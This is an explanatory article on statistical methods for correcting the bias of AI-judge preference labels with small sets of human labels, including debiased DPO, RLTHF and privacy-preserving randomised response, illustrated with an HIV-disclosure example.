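An AI judge can label 100,000 comparisons cheaply, but the labels will carry its biases. If people also label a small share of the comparisons, the developer can see where the judge disagrees with them. Just adding the human labels to the AI labels does little to correct the bias, because the AI labels outnumber them. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead use the human labels to measure the judge's bias and subtract it.

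### Subtracting the bias from the loss

Their method, debiased DPO, needs a large set of pairs with AI labels and a small set in which each pair has both a human label and an AI label. If L is the DPO loss for one pair, training minimises

corrected loss = average of L(AI label) over the large set − average of w × [L(AI label) − L(human label)] over the small set

The weight w is 1 when the same generator wrote the answers in both sets.

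The bracket is zero when the judge and the person agree, so only disagreements change the loss. Suppose the judge picks answer B, which urges HIV disclosure, and the person picks answer A, which leaves the decision open. The bracket then simplifies to −m, where m is the model's implied reward gap in favour of B. Subtracting −m adds m to the loss, so training reduces m and moves the model towards the person's choice.

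This correction can fix the one-sided judge in the earlier example, which always chose B although a quarter of the people preferred A. If people also disagree with the judge on 25% of the small set, the corrected loss is −log σ(m) + 0.25m, which is lowest at m = ln 3 = 1.10, the same gap that the people's labels give.

The correction can also learn that people who mention a violent former partner prefer A, if the small set includes some of their prompts. If one prompt in 100 mentions such a partner, there is a 37% chance that 100 human-labelled comparisons will include no such prompts.

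Often the human labels come from an older dataset, with answers by a different generator. The weight w adjusts for this:

w = [p(A) / p_old(A)] × [p(B) / p_old(B)]

Here p is the probability that the newer generator, which wrote the answers in the AI-labelled set, produces a given answer, and p_old is the same probability for the older generator. If the newer generator is four times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair counts double. The weights can become extreme for long answers. If the newer generator gives every word a 2% higher probability, a pair of answers totalling 200 words gets a weight of about 52, and a few such pairs can dominate the correction.

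The weights adjust for differences in the answers but not in the prompts. A developer might want to protect people by asking them only about harmless subjects, such as cooking. The small set would then measure the judge's bias about cooking but not about HIV.

### Simulated errors and real ones

Xia and colleagues simulated a bad AI judge in their main tests by flipping 40% of a dataset's labels at random. They restored the correct label for a random 20% of the pairs, which left about a third of the labels in the plain mixture wrong. The last test in the table used a real but weak judge, the small model Qwen3-1.7B. All the figures are win rates against reference answers, and the temperature was set to 0.1 to keep the models' word choice nearly fixed.

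| Task | Source of the AI labels | Plain mixture | Corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 40% random flips | 65.00% | 78.82% | 80.37% |
| Dialogue | 40% random flips | 55.30% | 67.05% | 68.02% |
| Dialogue | Weak real judge | 72.26% | 79.08% | 83.70% |

On summaries, the correction closed 90% of the gap between the plain mixture and a fully correct dataset. But the errors in this test were random flips, which are the easiest to correct, while real judges make systematic errors. Randomised response produces the same random flips at ε = 0.4, and a developer who knew the flip rate could correct for them without any human labels.

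The test with the weak judge is therefore more informative. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, stood in for people and also judged the final answers. The weak judge agreed with it on 62% of pairs, so the error rate was close to that of the random flips. But the correction closed only 60% of the gap, compared with 92% in the other dialogue test. The comparison is rough because the two tests also used different answers and different final judges.

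None of Xia and colleagues' tests compared a real AI judge with real people. The summary and dialogue tests with flipped labels used people's choices but no real AI judge, and in the film-review test, GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels. Both sets of pairs also came from the same pool, so the correct weight was always 1 and the main tests provide little evidence about the reweighting.

The researchers also developed debiased IPO (identity preference optimisation), which doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. It uses the judge's verdicts to estimate how often people would prefer the new model's answers to the old one's, then subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled pairs. In one test, the stand-in for people and the weaker judge agreed 78% of the time, which is closer to the agreement between people and a good AI judge. The correction raised the win rate only from 77.6%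 to 79.0%, while using correct labels for every pair gave 84.3%. Giving the trusted labels extra weight raised the win rate to 82.4%.

### When the correction adds too much noise

A bias estimate from a few human labels is uncertain. In the simplest case, a developer estimates what share of people prefer one kind of answer, and the true share is half. Each human label then has a variance of 0.25. If the AI judge disagrees with people a quarter of the time, equally often in each direction, the difference between its label and the human one also has a variance of 0.25. At 75% agreement, fully correcting an unlimited number of AI labels therefore gives an estimate exactly as precise as the human labels alone. Below 75%, the developer would do better to ignore the judge. The 21 judges that Cao and colleagues tested agreed with their reference labels 66.5% of the time on average.

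Giving the AI labels less weight helps. In the same example, a weight of one half makes 1,000 human labels as informative as about 1,333. But the best weight depends on the correlation between the two kinds of label, which the developer has to estimate from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that a correction tuned this way beats the human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of human labels.

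These results concern estimating an average. Training could benefit more, since AI labels cover many prompts that no person has labelled. But *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar limit applies to each training update. If a method removes all the bias, the randomness in the human labels sets a minimum level of noise that extra AI labels can't reduce.

Their solution is to leave some of the bias in. The best share of the bias to remove is approximately

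a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the judge's bias in the update, S is the part of the human labels' random variation that the AI labels can't predict, and n is the number of human labels. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the method removes half the bias with 100 human labels and 99% of it with 10,000. It estimates the right share as training proceeds.

Frankel and colleagues tested this on reward models, using a dataset in which they treated 5% of the labels as human. Three other reward models, which agreed with the dataset's labels 66% to 82% of the time, served in turn as the AI judge. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 73% to 78% with their method, 70% to 72% with a correction that removes all the bias, 64% to 71% with a plain mixture of human and AI labels, and 66% with the human labels alone.

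These gains are harder to interpret because the method still scored 71% when the judge was an untrained model that agreed with the labels half the time. Such a judge provides no information about preferences, so some of the improvement probably comes from steadier training. The DPO experiment also took its "human" labels from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI.

Leaving some bias in may be sensible when measuring general quality, but is riskier when measuring values. The method gives the AI judge a single weight for the whole batch, so good performance on everyday questions also increases its weight on contested ones.

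### Sending selected comparisons to people

Instead of correcting the judge's average error, a developer can look for the comparisons it probably got wrong and ask people about those. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in repeated rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from the labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs, and the system ranks them by how strongly the scores support GPT-4o's choice.
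3. Pairs with strong support keep their labels. Where the scores strongly contradict GPT-4o, the system reverses the label without asking anyone. People label pairs near the bottom of the ranking where the scores are less decisive.
4. A new reward model learns from the trusted pairs and the human labels, with each human label repeated, typically four times.

With human labels for 6% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of the Reddit summary data, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used the final reward models to label the full datasets and trained language models on those labels with direct preference optimization (DPO). Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

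| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, helpfulness and harmlessness | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting clearly made better use of the human labels than random selection did, but the accuracies are surprisingly high. Lee and colleagues used an estimate that people agree with each other on summaries only 73% to 77% of the time, so a model could predict individual labels with 88% accuracy only if the test labels were unusually consistent.

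Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage over the fully human dataset to filtering out noisy and biased examples. On contested questions, the same filter could remove minority views. Suppose GPT-4o usually picks the answer that recommends disclosure but correctly picks the other answer for someone with a violent former partner. The reward model may learn the general rule and contradict that label, which could then be reversed without a person seeing it.

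Consistent bias is also hard to find with this method. If the judge always favours disclosure, the reward model learns to favour it too, and those pairs go into the trusted group. People check a sample of the trusted pairs, but it is less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, that is fewer than ten, which might well include none about HIV.

A developer could avoid this by sending some randomly chosen pairs to people as well. The simple bias correction also requires random pairs, because a judge's error rate on difficult pairs is a poor guide to its overall error rate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the correction to comparisons chosen based on earlier answers, but uses it to rank finished models, not to train them.

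Difficult cases can also be sent to an AI judge instead of to people. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, train a reward model on human preferences and consult an AI judge when the reward model is unsure. They argue that strong judges cope better with unfamiliar inputs but cost too much to use every time. This approach helps privacy because it requires no further human labels. But a reward model may be unsure because people disagree, in which case the AI judge would decide the questions on which human opinion is most divided.

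### The correcting labels need protection too

A smaller set of human labels exposes fewer people, but each label has more influence. In debiased DPO with 100,000 AI-labelled pairs, 1,000 human-labelled pairs and weights of 1, each disagreement between a person and the AI judge influences the model at least 100 times as much as one AI label. Only people who disagree with the judge affect the correction. That could make their choices easier to recover from the finished model, but no published attack appears to have tested this.

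The developer could protect the human labels with randomised response, which flips some of them at random before they leave people's phones. Suppose an AI judge favours the longer answer in 70% of pairs and people favour it in 55%, a bias of 15 percentage points. With 1,000 unflipped human labels, the developer can estimate the human rate to within about 1.6 points (one standard error, the typical size of a chance error).

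At ε = 1, 26.9% of the labels flip, so about 52.3% of the reported labels favour the longer answer. The developer can undo the flips on average:

(52.3 − 26.9) / (100 − 2 × 26.9) = 0.55

The division more than doubles the chance error, to ±3.4 points.

| Privacy budget (ε) | Typical error with 1,000 labels | Labels needed for an error of ±1.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | ±1.6 points | 1,000 |
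| 2 | ±2.1 | 1,700 |
| 1 | ±3.4 | 4,700 |
| 0.5 | ±6.5 | 16,800 |
| 0.1 | ±31.6 | 405,000 |

At ε = 1, the developer needs about 4,700 labels, ideally each from a different person, to match the precision of 1,000 labels without privacy noise. Even so, 1,000 labels at ε = 1 are enough to detect a bias of 15 points easily. At ε = 0.1, a correction based on 1,000 labels would typically be off by twice the size of that bias, so it would be better to leave the bias uncorrected.

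Flipping also makes the AI labels less useful for estimating what people want, because it weakens their correlation with the human labels. In the earlier example with 75% agreement, making the best use of the AI labels was equivalent to having a third more human labels. After flipping at ε = 1, it is equivalent to having only about 6% more.

If the 1,000 people trust the developer with their true labels, it can count how many chose the longer answer and add noise to the count before using it. At ε = 1, a standard form of noise adds an error of about 0.14 points, which is negligible compared with the ±1.6 points of sampling error.

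That works for a bias the developer already knows about, such as length. Cao and colleagues' judges differed in how they weighted 87 qualities, and a developer who measured all 87 would have to divide the privacy budget among them. If the privacy losses simply add up, the noise on each measurement would grow to about 12 points. A developer who doesn't know what to measure has to use the individual labels in training, as debiased DPO does.

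In principle, debiased DPO can use human labels that have been randomly flipped for privacy. The developer would replace the human part of the loss with a version that corrects for the flips on average. By the post-processing property, later training and model selection keep the privacy guarantee if they use the flipped labels rather than the true ones, as *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) confirms. Picking the best version of the finished model by testing it against people's true choices would break the guarantee.

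No published experiment appears to have trained a model with both an outside AI judge and a correction from privately randomised human labels. The closest is PROPS, but its labelling model was trained on the same dataset's randomised labels. Teku and colleagues also estimate a single error rate for that model, which can't distinguish a judge that errs at random from one that always favours disclosure. The developer could estimate the rate separately for different subjects or kinds of answer, which would reveal a one-sided judge if each group had enough labels.

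If privacy noise were added to the human labels, Frankel and colleagues' method would rely more on the judge. In the example with 100 human labels, it removed half the judge's bias. If flipping labels at ε = 1 made their unpredictable variation 4.7 times as large, the best share to remove would fall to about 18%.

The correction may miss a serious bias on narrow subjects. With 50 human comparisons about HIV disclosure, the developer can estimate how often people prefer disclosure to within about ±7 points without privacy, or ±15 points if answers are randomly flipped at ε = 1. With an error of ±15 points, an AI judge that favored disclosure 15 points more often than people did could easily appear unbiased.
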